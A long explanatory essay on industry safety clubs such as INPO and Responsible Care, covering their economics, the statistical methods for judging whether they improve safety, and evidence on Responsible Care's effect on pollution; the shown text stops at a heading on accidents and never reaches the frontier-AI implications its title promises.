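# When industry self-regulation improves safety: the evidence from nuclear power, chemicals, oil, forestry and mining, and what it implies for frontier AI

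## What an industry safety club is and which problem it addresses

An industry safety club is a voluntary association of firms that sets a safety or environmental code for its members beyond what the law requires. The two best-known clubs are American. Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and US chemical makers adopted the Responsible Care code in 1989, five years after a chemical release at Bhopal in India killed thousands. Oil, forestry and mining companies have also written codes. Some clubs inspect their members' plants, while others collect a signed self-assessment once a year.

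The word "club" comes from economics. James Buchanan wrote in 1965 about goods that many people can enjoy at once but that an owner can deny to those who do not pay, such as a golf course or a toll bridge. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, apply the idea to firms. Members share a good name that only they may use, and their main cost of joining is following the code. A stricter code makes the name more valuable but costs more to follow, so fewer firms join, while a lax code can attract many firms without requiring them to change anything.

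### Regulators, government programmes and company promises

A regulator's rules bind every firm in its territory. In US nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses plants, inspects them and fines operators that break its rules, according to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. INPO cannot license or fine anyone, but the utilities that oversee it have given it authority to press any one of them to change, an arrangement the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls unique. A club can work alongside a regulator. In 2010 a White House commission considered whether the oil industry should have its own INPO, and its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

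Governments also run voluntary programmes that can look much like clubs, but only a government can reward members with fewer inspections or lighter paperwork. The programmes' demands on members vary widely. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) describes the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1991 to cut releases of seventeen toxic chemicals. A company joined by sending a short letter promising to reduce its releases of at least one of the chemicals by any amount, and the agency sent back a certificate. The promise was not legally binding, and the agency did not check whether individual companies kept it.

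A single firm can write its own code, but it has trouble making the code credible, because outsiders mostly cannot see whether the firm follows it and the management that wrote it can rewrite it. Potoski and Prakash think a club's rules are harder to change. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, adopts or amends a standard only if two-thirds of the members that helped to draft it and three-quarters of all voting members agree. But a club's sponsor can still gain a reputation for strictness and then quietly weaken the code, and outsiders have particular reason to suspect an industry's own association of doing this.

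### A reputation that firms hold in common

Firms have a reason to care about each other's safety when outsiders cannot tell them apart. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that polls for the US chemical industry found that people did not distinguish individual companies from the industry as a whole, unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. The industry then shares a single reputation, called a reputational commons, which one firm's accident can damage for all. INPO's founding chairman described the position of nuclear operators after Three Mile Island by saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

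Share prices give some idea of the size of the effect. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, collects the studies. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of fifty rivals fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had issued the recall. Electric utilities as a group lost market value after Three Mile Island. Barnett and King concede that this research does not isolate the cause. A rival's shares may fall because the public lumps all firms together, or because investors suspect that the rival has the same fault in its own plant. Governments can spread the cost more directly. The US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up.

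Shared losses do not always lead to a club. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* contrasts chemicals with pharmaceuticals. A 1998 study estimated that drug side effects killed more than 100,000 people a year in the United States, yet drug makers still had no plans for a code. Patients benefit from medicines directly, whereas chemical, oil and wood-pulp companies sell mostly to other manufacturers, so the public knows their risks much better than their uses. A few very large firms also dominate these industries, and a large firm bears so much of the shared loss that it may find a club worth starting even if smaller rivals contribute little.

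### Ten firms and a penalty

Suppose that ten firms each face a 4 percent chance of a disaster every year, and that each can cut its own chance to 1 percent by spending $5 million a year. A disaster costs the firm that has it $100 million. It also costs each of the other nine $20 million, because the firms share a reputation.

The spending costs a firm 5 but lowers its own expected loss by only 3 (3 percent of 100), so it is not worthwhile for the firm alone. It is worthwhile for the group, which loses 280 in a disaster, because it lowers the group's expected loss by 8.4 (3 percent of 280). The table gives one firm's expected cost per year, including the 5 if the firm spends it.

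| | The other nine spend | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| The firm spends | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| The firm does not | 5.8 | 11.2 |

A firm saves 2 a year by not spending, whatever the others do. But if none of the ten spends, each pays 11.2 a year, compared with 7.8 if they all spend. Economists describe the firm in the lower left corner, which pays 5.8, as free riding because it benefits from the shared reputation without paying for the effort that protects it.

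A club can close the gap of 2 by inspecting firms and penalising those that skip the work. If inspectors catch half of those firms, the penalty must exceed 4, because half of 4 is 2. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 20.

However, members can resign. A firm that leaves while the others carry on also pays 5.8, so no penalty will keep it in the club unless membership is worth at least 2 a year. Membership might bring customers who buy only from members, or cheaper insurance. Some trade associations make adopting the code a condition of membership, which ties it to benefits that firms already want, such as lobbying.

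The sums above also count harm to workers and neighbours only where it comes back to the firms as bad publicity or lawsuits. Suppose the ten firms leave their plants as they are and pay for a publicity campaign that lowers the damage a disaster does to each bystander firm from 20 to 5. Each firm then saves 5.4 a year. If the campaign costs each of them less than 2, they gain more from it than from the safety programme, but the industry still has a disaster every two and a half years on average instead of every ten. King and Lenox likewise argue that chemical makers set out to protect their reputation, which is only indirectly tied to clean air and water, and that an association can improve public perception without addressing the problem.

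### What can go wrong inside the club

Shirking, which economists call moral hazard, means joining and signing the code but not doing the work. In the ten-firm example, a member calculates that it should shirk when the penalty is below 4. Potoski and Prakash point out that calculation is only one possible reason. A firm may also shirk because nobody in the industry thinks badly of it for doing so, or because it lacks the staff and knowledge to comply, as happens with small firms that joined under pressure from a customer. Inspections backed by a penalty help when the firm is calculating, but the small firm needs training, and a penalty may drive it out.

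Adverse selection is the tendency of poor performers to join a club because they benefit most from its good name. Suppose membership reduces the cost of a disaster to a firm from 100 to 80, because the firm can show a court or a newspaper that it followed accepted practice. Membership is then worth 0.2 a year to a firm with a 1 percent annual chance of disaster, and 1.6 to a firm with an 8 percent chance. Unless the club screens applicants or makes members do the safety work, the most dangerous firms have the most reason to apply.

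Symbolic adoption means taking on a code's outward form without changing practice. It overlaps with shirking but need not involve an intention to cheat, since managers may believe that a new manual and committee have made the plant safer. Codes that prescribe procedures but not results make this easy. Responsible Care's pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could have met it with a programme to use less office paper.

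One bad member may matter more than the ten-firm example suggests, because in that example each firm's effort counts separately. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that its level depends on whoever contributes least. In that case, nine careful firms gain little if the tenth doesn't change.

### Two rival predictions

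Scholars draw opposite conclusions from all this, and King and Lenox turn the disagreement into predictions that data can test.

Some expect a club to work without formal penalties. Chief executives who learn, even in a closed meeting, that their company ranks last will be embarrassed and act. Writing a code together can change what managers regard as their job, for example by extending it to what customers do with a chemical after it leaves the factory. Engineers who meet at the club's workshops learn methods that both save money and cut pollution. If this is right, members should improve faster than comparable non-members, with the worst performers probably gaining most. In the example of the ten firms, shared know-how that cuts the cost of safety from 5 to below 3 would make the spending worthwhile for each firm on its own, and embarrassment that hurts as much as a loss of more than 4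 would have the same effect as a fine.

Others expect a club without sanctions to become a smoke screen for poor performers. Before the club, each firm responded to outside pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something about the firm from its response. Once all the firms display the same code, outsiders lose that information. A poor performer can hide behind its membership and, no longer under pressure, may spend less on safety than before. Members should then improve more slowly than non-members. The smoke screen works only while outsiders find it very hard to measure a member's performance themselves, so the prediction is weaker for an industry that has to publish good data.

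*The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares more than 400 programmes, partly supports the second camp, because weak rules on monitoring and enforcement leave members free to shirk. But it rated the programmes' rules, which alone cannot show how many members do shirk.

Antitrust law also often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other, and a board member of the chemical makers' association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO has found ways around this limit. It has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown, and its confidential ratings affect what members pay for insurance, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

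Potoski and Prakash use the term preemption for the more cynical view that firms start clubs mainly to avoid new regulation. They consider this view plausible for many industry codes but give the founding motive little weight, because a club started as a defence against regulators may later become serious. They judge a club by whether its members' conduct changes.

The table shows who inspects and the worst sanction in five American clubs. The entries for the four trade-association codes reflect Nash's findings from around 2000. Environmental groups sponsored a rival forestry scheme, the Forest Stewardship Council. Offshore drillers faced the same questions after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, and mining companies did after a mine-waste dam collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, in 2019.

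| Club | Industry | Founded | Trigger | Who inspects | Worst sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nuclear power | 1979 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO staff and experts from other members | Referral to the NRC, once followed by a shutdown |
| Responsible Care | Chemicals | 1989 | Bhopal, 1984 | The member itself; optional review by industry managers and outsiders | Expulsion on paper; in practice, exposure to fellow members |
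| Strategies for Today's Environmental Partnership | Oil | 1990 | Exxon Valdez spill, 1989 | No outsider, unless the member chooses | None that Nash records |
| Responsible Distribution Process | Chemical distribution | 1991 | No accident; questions from chemical manufacturers | Independent auditors, every three years | Expulsion, which the association has used |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Forestry | 1994 | No accident; hostile opinion polls | No outsider, unless the member chooses | Expulsion |

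## How to measure whether a club made its members safer

A club has made its members safer if they have fewer or milder accidents than they would have had without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the club, so researchers estimate it from the record of a comparison group. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) lists six families of methods for doing this. One is the experiment, which assigns the treatment at random, but clubs do not admit members at random.

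Researchers usually choose an outcome, then a comparison group, then account for members having chosen to join, and finally check whether the result holds under other reasonable versions of the analysis. A different choice at any step can reverse the conclusion.

### Choosing an outcome

In a hypothetical industry, club members cut their toxic emissions from 100 tonnes a year to 80, while non-members cut theirs from 60 to 42.

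| | Before the club | After | Fall in tonnes | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Non-members | 60 | 42 | 18 | 30% |

Members improved more than non-members in tonnes but less in percentage terms, so a club's supporters and critics could each cite a correct figure from this table and reach opposite conclusions.

The tonnes a plant emits also depend on how much it produces. In their study of Responsible Care, King and Lenox predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, then scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This lets researchers compare large plants with small ones. But this method makes the average score in each branch zero every year, so the scores cannot show whether the whole industry became cleaner.

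Employee numbers are a rough guide to output. A plant that automates will pollute more per worker even if it pollutes no more per tonne of product. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, repeated their analysis with total pollution and with pollution divided by the square of the number of employees. They distrusted the output figures that plants report to the government, because a plant whose output has fallen by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

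Some chemicals are also far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox weighted each one by the smallest spill that a firm must report by law, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, but their weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with a newer government scale and 0.13 with a Purdue University scale that counts only harm to people. Their findings still held when they used the Purdue scale instead.

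### Comparing members with similar firms

The simplest method is to compare members' accident rates with non-members', but this can mislead because it doesn't account for which firms join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents after allowing for which firms joined, even though plants owned by members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year), compared with 1.12 for other plants.

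Regression can adjust for some of the differences between members and non-members. The researcher fits an equation that predicts each plant's accidents from its membership and from other factors, such as its size, products and past inspections. The membership term estimates the difference in accidents between a member and a non-member that are alike in those other respects. It measures the club's effect only if the equation includes everything that influences both joining and safety. Management's attitude to risk influences both, and no government database records it.

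The direction of the resulting selection bias is hard to predict. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that firms struggling to cut pollution may join to learn from others, which makes the club look less effective than it is. Firms that were going to clean up anyway may also join, and the club then looks more effective than it is.

Controlling for more variables can make an estimate worse. If a club works by persuading members to hire safety engineers, a researcher who controls for the number of safety engineers removes the effect they are trying to measure.

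Matching pairs each member with a non-member that closely resembles it and compares the pairs. The researcher doesn't have to guess the shape of an equation, but still has to measure everything that matters and find similar non-members, which can be scarce. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) uses data on 1,460 American chemical plants. Publicly traded companies owned 86 percent of the Responsible Care plants but 30 percent of the others, and member firms emitted about ten times as much on average as non-member firms. If a researcher discards the members that have no match, the result applies only to the smaller, less typical members. Studies of forest certification also use matching, but they compare plots of forest.

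### Comparing changes over time

Researchers can control for some unmeasured differences between plants by comparing each plant with itself over time. They give each plant its own baseline in the regression, called a fixed effect, which removes the influence of anything about the plant that doesn't change, such as its location. The estimate then depends on plants whose owners joined or left the club during the study. King and Lenox counted 130 members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, in 1990 and 160 in 1996, among roughly 1,500 firms. When they added fixed effects, their estimate of the program's effect was no longer statistically significant. They thought this was largely because so few firms had joined or left.

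Fixed effects also fail when something else that affects safety changes as the firm joins. A new chief executive may sign up to the code and make safety improvements that he or she would have made without it. Or a firm may join after a terrible year. A plant with a large accidental release this year will probably have a smaller one next year whatever its managers do, because of regression to the mean, and a careless researcher will credit the club with the improvement.

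Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. In the invented industry it gives 18 − 20 = −2, so the club lowered members' emissions by 2 tonnes. The method allows for members starting out dirtier, and it cancels anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession or a new federal rule. It works only if, without the club, members would have changed by the same amount as non-members, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

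"The same amount" can mean tonnes or percentages. If members would have cut 18 tonnes like everyone else, they would have ended at 82, so the club saved 2 tonnes. If they would have cut 30 percent, they would have ended at 70, so the club added 10. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved that the assumption holds on every such scale only if, in essence, chance decided who joined, emissions would have stayed the same without the club, or the firms are a mixture of these two kinds. An industry whose dirtier firms join while everyone's emissions are falling fits none of these cases, so a researcher has to justify choosing tonnes or percentages.

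Data from the years before the club can help show whether to compare tonnes or percentages. Suppose that members had earlier gone from 125 tonnes to 100 and non-members from 75 to 60. Each group cut its emissions by a fifth, so the trends were parallel in percentages but not in tonnes. This favours comparing percentages, and therefore the conclusion that the club did harm, though trends that matched in the past can still diverge later. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reviews further precautions, including tools for testing how large a violation of parallel trends would have to be to overturn the result.

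The standard regression can also mislead when firms join in different years, because it partly uses early joiners as a comparison for late ones. Suppose one firm joins in 2010 and the club makes its accidents fall by 2 every year. Another joins in 2015 and the club makes its accidents fall by 1 that year. Compared with the early joiner, the late joiner did worse by 1, so joining seems to have harmed it, although the club helped both firms. Newer methods compare a joiner only with firms that have not yet joined.

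*How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) reanalysed 1,430 results from 116 economics papers and found that the newer methods reversed the sign in 12.0 to 14.9 percent of comparisons. Many of these reversals may be noise, since the sign changed and the two estimates differed significantly in only 2.8 to 3.9 percent of comparisons. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) found more reversals in business journals, 18.0 to 25.1 percent, though its comparisons come from fewer than thirty papers. Disagreement between older and newer methods was concentrated partly in studies where every unit eventually received the treatment, as happens when a whole industry joins a club in stages.

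### Finding something that affects joining but not safety

An instrumental variable is something that affects whether a firm joins but affects its safety in no other way. Suppose some firms own a plant in a state whose laws already require most of what the club's code requires. Joining costs these firms little, so 60 percent of them join, compared with 40 percent of other firms. At plants outside that state, these firms have 0.9 accidents per 100 plant-years and other firms have 1.0. If owning a plant in the strict state affects accidents elsewhere only by making membership more likely, the extra 20 percentage points of membership prevented 0.1 accidents per 100 plant-years. Membership therefore prevents 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 accidents per 100 plant-years.

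Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reasoned similarly. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper, but that pressure does not directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. With instruments like this, the estimated excess pollution at members' plants shrank by at least three-quarters, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of firm that joined.

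The estimate is wrong if the instrument affects the outcome in any way other than through membership. If Dow's engineers copy the New Jersey equipment in Louisiana, the instrument affects pollution there directly. Statistical tests can expose some bad instruments, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid. A weak instrument, one that barely changes membership, can also produce a badly wrong estimate. If 42 percent of the firms in the example had joined instead of 60 percent, the same gap of 0.1 accidents would imply that membership prevents 5 accidents per 100 plant-years, five times as many as the other firms' plants have.

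Researchers can disagree about whether an instrument influences joining. In their study of accidents, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used as an instrument the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which plants must control by law. They argued that firms with a high share could join at little extra cost, and such firms joined more often in their data for 1988 to 2001. Li and colleagues expected the reverse, because firms already burdened by regulation might not want further obligations, and the share had no significant effect on joining in their data for 1995 to 2010.

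### Checking that the result survives

Every analysis involves many choices that another competent researcher could have made differently, so researchers usually check whether the result holds when they change them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger varied the instrumental variables, the measure of pollution, the period and the plants they included, and never found a significant reduction in pollution.

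A result deserves little trust if it depends on one choice of method. Li and colleagues tested whether compulsory outside audits reduced accidents at Responsible Care plants, year by year. For 2010, the estimated effect was a significant reduction in accidents with one way of applying their instruments and a significant increase with another. Some significant results are to be expected by chance, because a researcher who runs twenty tests at the 5% level on a club that does nothing will get one on average.

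Researchers can also run a placebo test by pretending that the club began several years before it did. If members appear to benefit from that earlier date, they were already improving faster than non-members for some other reason.

### Why rare disasters defeat statistics

The accidents that lead industries to found clubs are too rare for most of these methods. Suppose that a club cuts the annual chance of a serious accident from 1.0 percent to 0.7 percent per plant. Researchers conventionally want a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time when a club does nothing, and that detects a real effect 80 percent of the time. The number of plant-years they need in each group is

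n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accident rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent standards. With rates of 0.010 and 0.007, n comes to about 14,700. The United States has about 95 operating reactors, so its whole fleet would take roughly 150 years to supply one group, and the researchers would need another group of the same size without a club.

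Nuclear meltdowns are much rarer. If a reactor's annual chance of a meltdown fell from 1 in 10,000 to 0.7 in 10,000, a study would need about 1.5 million reactor-years in each group to detect the drop, by the same formula.

Studies with too few accidents often find "no significant effect", which readers easily mistake for "no effect". Li and colleagues had 21,741 plant-years but only 150 accidents. They estimated that outside audits raised the accident rate by 0.09 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.27. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.44 points to a rise of about 0.62. Members' plants had an accident in 0.81 percent of plant-years, so the data are consistent with audits having cut accidents by about half or raised them by about three quarters.

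### Substitutes, and what firms choose to report

Researchers therefore turn to events that happen more often than accidents. King and Lenox used emissions partly because accidents were too rare to show much about a firm. Others count injuries, near misses (events that could have become accidents) or unplanned shutdowns, which INPO tracks at its members' reactors.

A substitute measure is useful only if it moves with the risk of disaster. Handrails and better boots prevent falls but do nothing about a runaway chemical reaction, so a plant's injury rate can drop while its chance of exploding stays the same. Emissions have the same weakness. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found opposite results for Responsible Care when they measured pollution and when they measured accidents. Testing whether plants with many near misses go on to have more disasters would show whether near misses are a good substitute,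 but the data lack the disasters needed for that test.

Unplanned shutdowns are hard to hide, because the plant stops sending power to the grid. But a shutdown may mean that the safety system worked as it should. If a club ranks plants by their shutdowns, managers also have a reason to keep a reactor running when they should stop it as a precaution.

A near miss enters the records only if someone reports it. Suppose a firm has 100 near misses a year and its staff report 20. It joins a club that encourages reporting, and the next year it has 80 near misses, of which staff report 40. The real number has fallen by a fifth, but the recorded number has doubled. A club that improves both safety and reporting may therefore look like a failure for several years. A club that embarrasses members for high counts may look successful because staff stop reporting.

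Legally required reports can be biased too. King and Lenox warn that Responsible Care members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms and so looked dirtier. Fixed effects remove this bias if members were always more careful by the same amount, but not if joining the club made them more careful. Reporting thresholds can also distort the data. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or uses more than 10,000, so a plant that cuts its use below the limit can drop out of the data just when it has improved.

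Deaths are the hardest outcome to conceal, but they are less common. Only 69 of the 150 accidents in Li and colleagues' data were fatal. Researchers can also check firms' reports against records the firms do not write, such as air monitor readings, insurance claims or hospital admissions. If near-miss reports double while serious injuries in hospital records stay level, better reporting is a likelier explanation than an increase in near misses.

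### When every firm joins at once

All the comparisons above need firms outside the club, and US nuclear power has none, because every utility that runs a reactor belongs to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all firms in other concentrated industries tend to adopt a code at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify, but most chemical firms stayed out of Responsible Care.

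The main evidence must then come from comparing safety before and after the club was founded. This comparison is most convincing when the data cover many years before the club and show a sharp change when it began. But an accident that prompts an industry to found a club usually prompts other changes too. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its own rules, and operators were gaining experience every year. Foreign reactors, or coal plants run by the same utilities, can serve as a rough comparison. Researchers can also compare plants that the club's inspectors have already visited with plants still waiting for a visit. But this measures the effect of an inspection and misses any effect the club has on every plant from the first day.

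Even when some firms stay outside a club, they may be a poor comparison group, because the club may change their behavior too. King and Lenox found that emissions fell faster across the chemical industry after Responsible Care began, mostly because non-members improved faster. They suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, subtracting the non-members' improvement from the members' understates what the club achieved. If new regulation caused the non-members' improvement, the subtraction does not understate the club's effect. The emissions data alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

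Case studies can show how a club produces a change. A researcher might establish that the club's inspectors found a faulty valve, that the regulator had missed it, that managers had refused to pay for a repair, and that they paid after other chief executives heard about it. That is good evidence that the club made this plant safer, but it does not show how often clubs have this effect. A researcher who relies on the club for access may also see mainly the successes. Case studies are better at disproving claims. If a club says it disciplines poor performers and none of its former staff can recall an instance, the claim is probably false.

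Share prices are another kind of evidence. A researcher estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, then measures how far they depart from that pattern in the days after a rival's accident. If, for example, bystander firms' shares fell 2 percent after an accident before the club existed but 0.5 percent once it had formed, investors have become less worried that one firm's accident will hurt the others. Barnett and King applied this method to chemical firms before and after Responsible Care.

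Investors care about what an accident will cost the company, which depends only partly on how safe its plants are. So the ten firms' publicity campaign would look like a success in the share-price data even if disasters were as frequent as before.

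## Responsible Care's effect on pollution and accidents

Most American chemical firms never joined Responsible Care, so researchers can compare members with outsiders. Two teams studied pollution in the programme's early years, and neither found that members cut it faster than similar firms. One of the teams also estimated that members had far fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme, but the evidence for this is thin.

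### The programme before outside audits

The programme began in Canada, where the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979 that no company had to follow (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). Several members hesitated to sign it, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use it as the standard of proper care after an accident. After the Bhopal disaster, the association made signing a condition of membership. Company experts then drafted six detailed codes, and each went through six or seven drafts on average before the association's board and a panel of outside experts, environmentalists and labour advocates accepted it.

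The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its own version of Responsible Care in October 1989. According to King and Lenox, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The association's members, about 180 firms by the late 1990s, made most of the country's chemicals, and all of them had to adopt the programme. It consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The principles are broad promises, such as responding to community concerns. The codes cover emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health, distribution, and what customers do with the product.

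The codes left each firm to set its own targets, and the association told companies in one publication to "move at the pace that's right for them". Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. The association's stated policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote in 2000. Its Canadian counterpart asked one company to leave for neglecting the public outreach the programme required.

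The American association relied mainly on peer pressure among executives. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe quarterly regional meetings at which chief executives of leading firms pressed lagging firms to follow the codes. From 1996, managers from other companies could also review a member's systems, but Li and colleagues note that this review did not check for regulatory violations.

Outsiders found it hard to check what members were doing. Li and colleagues report that the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

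In 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, approved compulsory outside audits, which began in 2005. The programme still runs, and nearly 1,200 plants undergo the audits, according to the council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024). The studies described below test the earlier version, which had no such audits.

### Whether members cleaned up faster

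King and Lenox collected the yearly emissions reports of 3,606 chemical plants for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government register. They scored each plant on its releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for the plant's size and branch of industry. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

King and Lenox first compared members with other firms in 1990. Members were larger, more focused on chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised the company or its brands. Members also worked in dirtier branches of the industry and polluted more than other firms in the same branch. This fits the theory of adverse selection, but it is weak evidence that firms joined to hide their poor performance. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's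 data, 89 percent of members' plants belonged to firms that had joined the trade association before Responsible Care existed. King and Lenox also found no rush of dirty firms into the programme after 1990.

They then compared how much members' and non-members' scores improved each year from 1990 to 1996. The table shows the difference between members' improvement and that of comparable non-members, with the standard error in brackets. A negative number means that members improved more slowly.

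| | Comparing firms | Comparing plants |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.021 (0.008) |
| With fixed effects | −0.070 (0.040) | −0.009 (0.021) |

Both estimates in the main model are statistically significant but small. A firm's score typically changed by about 0.4 from one year to the next (one standard deviation), so a gap of 0.045 is about a ninth of the typical change.

Neither estimate is significant once King and Lenox add fixed effects. The gap shrinks by more than half in the comparison of plants. It grows in the comparison of firms, but its standard error almost triples because so few firms joined or left the program. The 95 percent confidence interval for firms runs from about −0.15 to +0.01, which is consistent with a sizeable harm but at most a very small benefit.

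The claim that Responsible Care members improved more slowly is stronger than the main comparison in King and Lenox's paper supports. They called for "caution in strongly asserting a negative influence" and listed the hypothesis that members improve less as "weakly supported". They were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster. Others have left out the caution. The Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, described members' improvement as "significantly slower than the chemical industry as a whole" in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite the paper as evidence that voluntary programmes can be "counter-productive at worst".

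Another test in the same paper gives the critics stronger support. King and Lenox extended the comparison back to 1987, treating firms that belonged to the trade association before 1990 as members. This gave them a before-and-after comparison for every member, so the result no longer depended on the few firms that switched. Before 1990, members and non-members cut their emissions at about the same yearly rate. After 1990, non-members' yearly cut grew by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. The gap of roughly 9 points remained significant and grew slightly when they added fixed effects.

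Members did not start polluting more, however. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period. When King and Lenox compared plants instead of firms, the annual rate of reduction rose for both groups, by about 6 percentage points for members and 13 for non-members. But only three years of data precede the programme, too few to establish that the two groups were on parallel paths before it began. The percentages also aren't adjusted for each plant's output, so members whose output grew faster would look worse than they were. And if the programme pushed non-members to improve, part of the gap between the groups is due to its success.

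### Whether membership raised pollution

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted that King and Lenox's fixed-effects result could show much. King and Lenox had employee numbers only for 1996, so they estimated earlier numbers partly from output figures in the government register. Errors in those numbers tend to pull the estimated effect towards zero, so King and Lenox could have missed a real effect in either direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compiled employee numbers directly, followed plants until 2001, and used instrumental variables to account for firms choosing whether to join.

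The study's 2013 journal version differs a good deal from an earlier working paper, which covers 2,735 plants. In the working paper, members' plants averaged 264 employees, compared with 102 at other plants, and released about three times as much toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. A regression that adjusted for measured differences estimated that members' plants released roughly a quarter more pollution per employee than similar plants. With the instruments, the gap fell to 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase.

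Gamper-Rabindran and Finger conclude from this interval that any reduction must have been small, but the interval describes the effect in a single year. Their model predicts a plant's pollution partly from its pollution the year before, and about nine-tenths of any difference carries over. A 2 percent reduction that recurred every year would therefore become much larger over time, as would a 12 percent increase. This makes the interval less informative about firms that had belonged for a decade.

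According to the working paper's abstract, members also raised their pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. Those figures come from analyses that split the years into blocks, and they were significant only at the 10 percent level. For some other blocks, the increase was as low as 2 percent and not significant.

The published article covers 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms and reaches a much more negative conclusion. Members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme, and 15.1 percent more after adjusting for size. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year on average, so joining offset about four years of average reductions.

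The estimated increase in pollution among members rose from 5 percent in the working paper to more than 15 percent in the later version, even though the same researchers studied the same industry over the same years with the same kind of instruments. Within the working paper, replacing each plant's pollution the year before with a plant fixed effect raised the estimate from 5 to 11 percent, and neither figure was statistically significant. Every version estimates more pollution among members, so the finding that the programme did not reduce pollution is much more reliable than any figure for how much it raised pollution.

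Responsible Care may have helped some members pollute less. In the working paper, the plants that had polluted most were the most likely to reduce their pollution after joining, while cleaner plants tended to increase theirs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that dirty plants learned methods from other members, and that cleaner firms treated membership as a substitute for further effort. Regulators might also have watched members less closely. Among members' plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a significant reduction in pollution in only 77 plant-years, compared with a significant increase in 2,459.

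The industry's own figures look better, but they don't show whether Responsible Care caused the improvement. Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while output grew. They add that government reporting rules, a separate government programme and legal limits on some chemicals contributed. The American Chemistry Council reports that its members have cut emissions of sulphur oxides by 45 percent since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 percent. These figures cover only members, so they don't show whether members did better than other companies.

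### Whether members had fewer accidents

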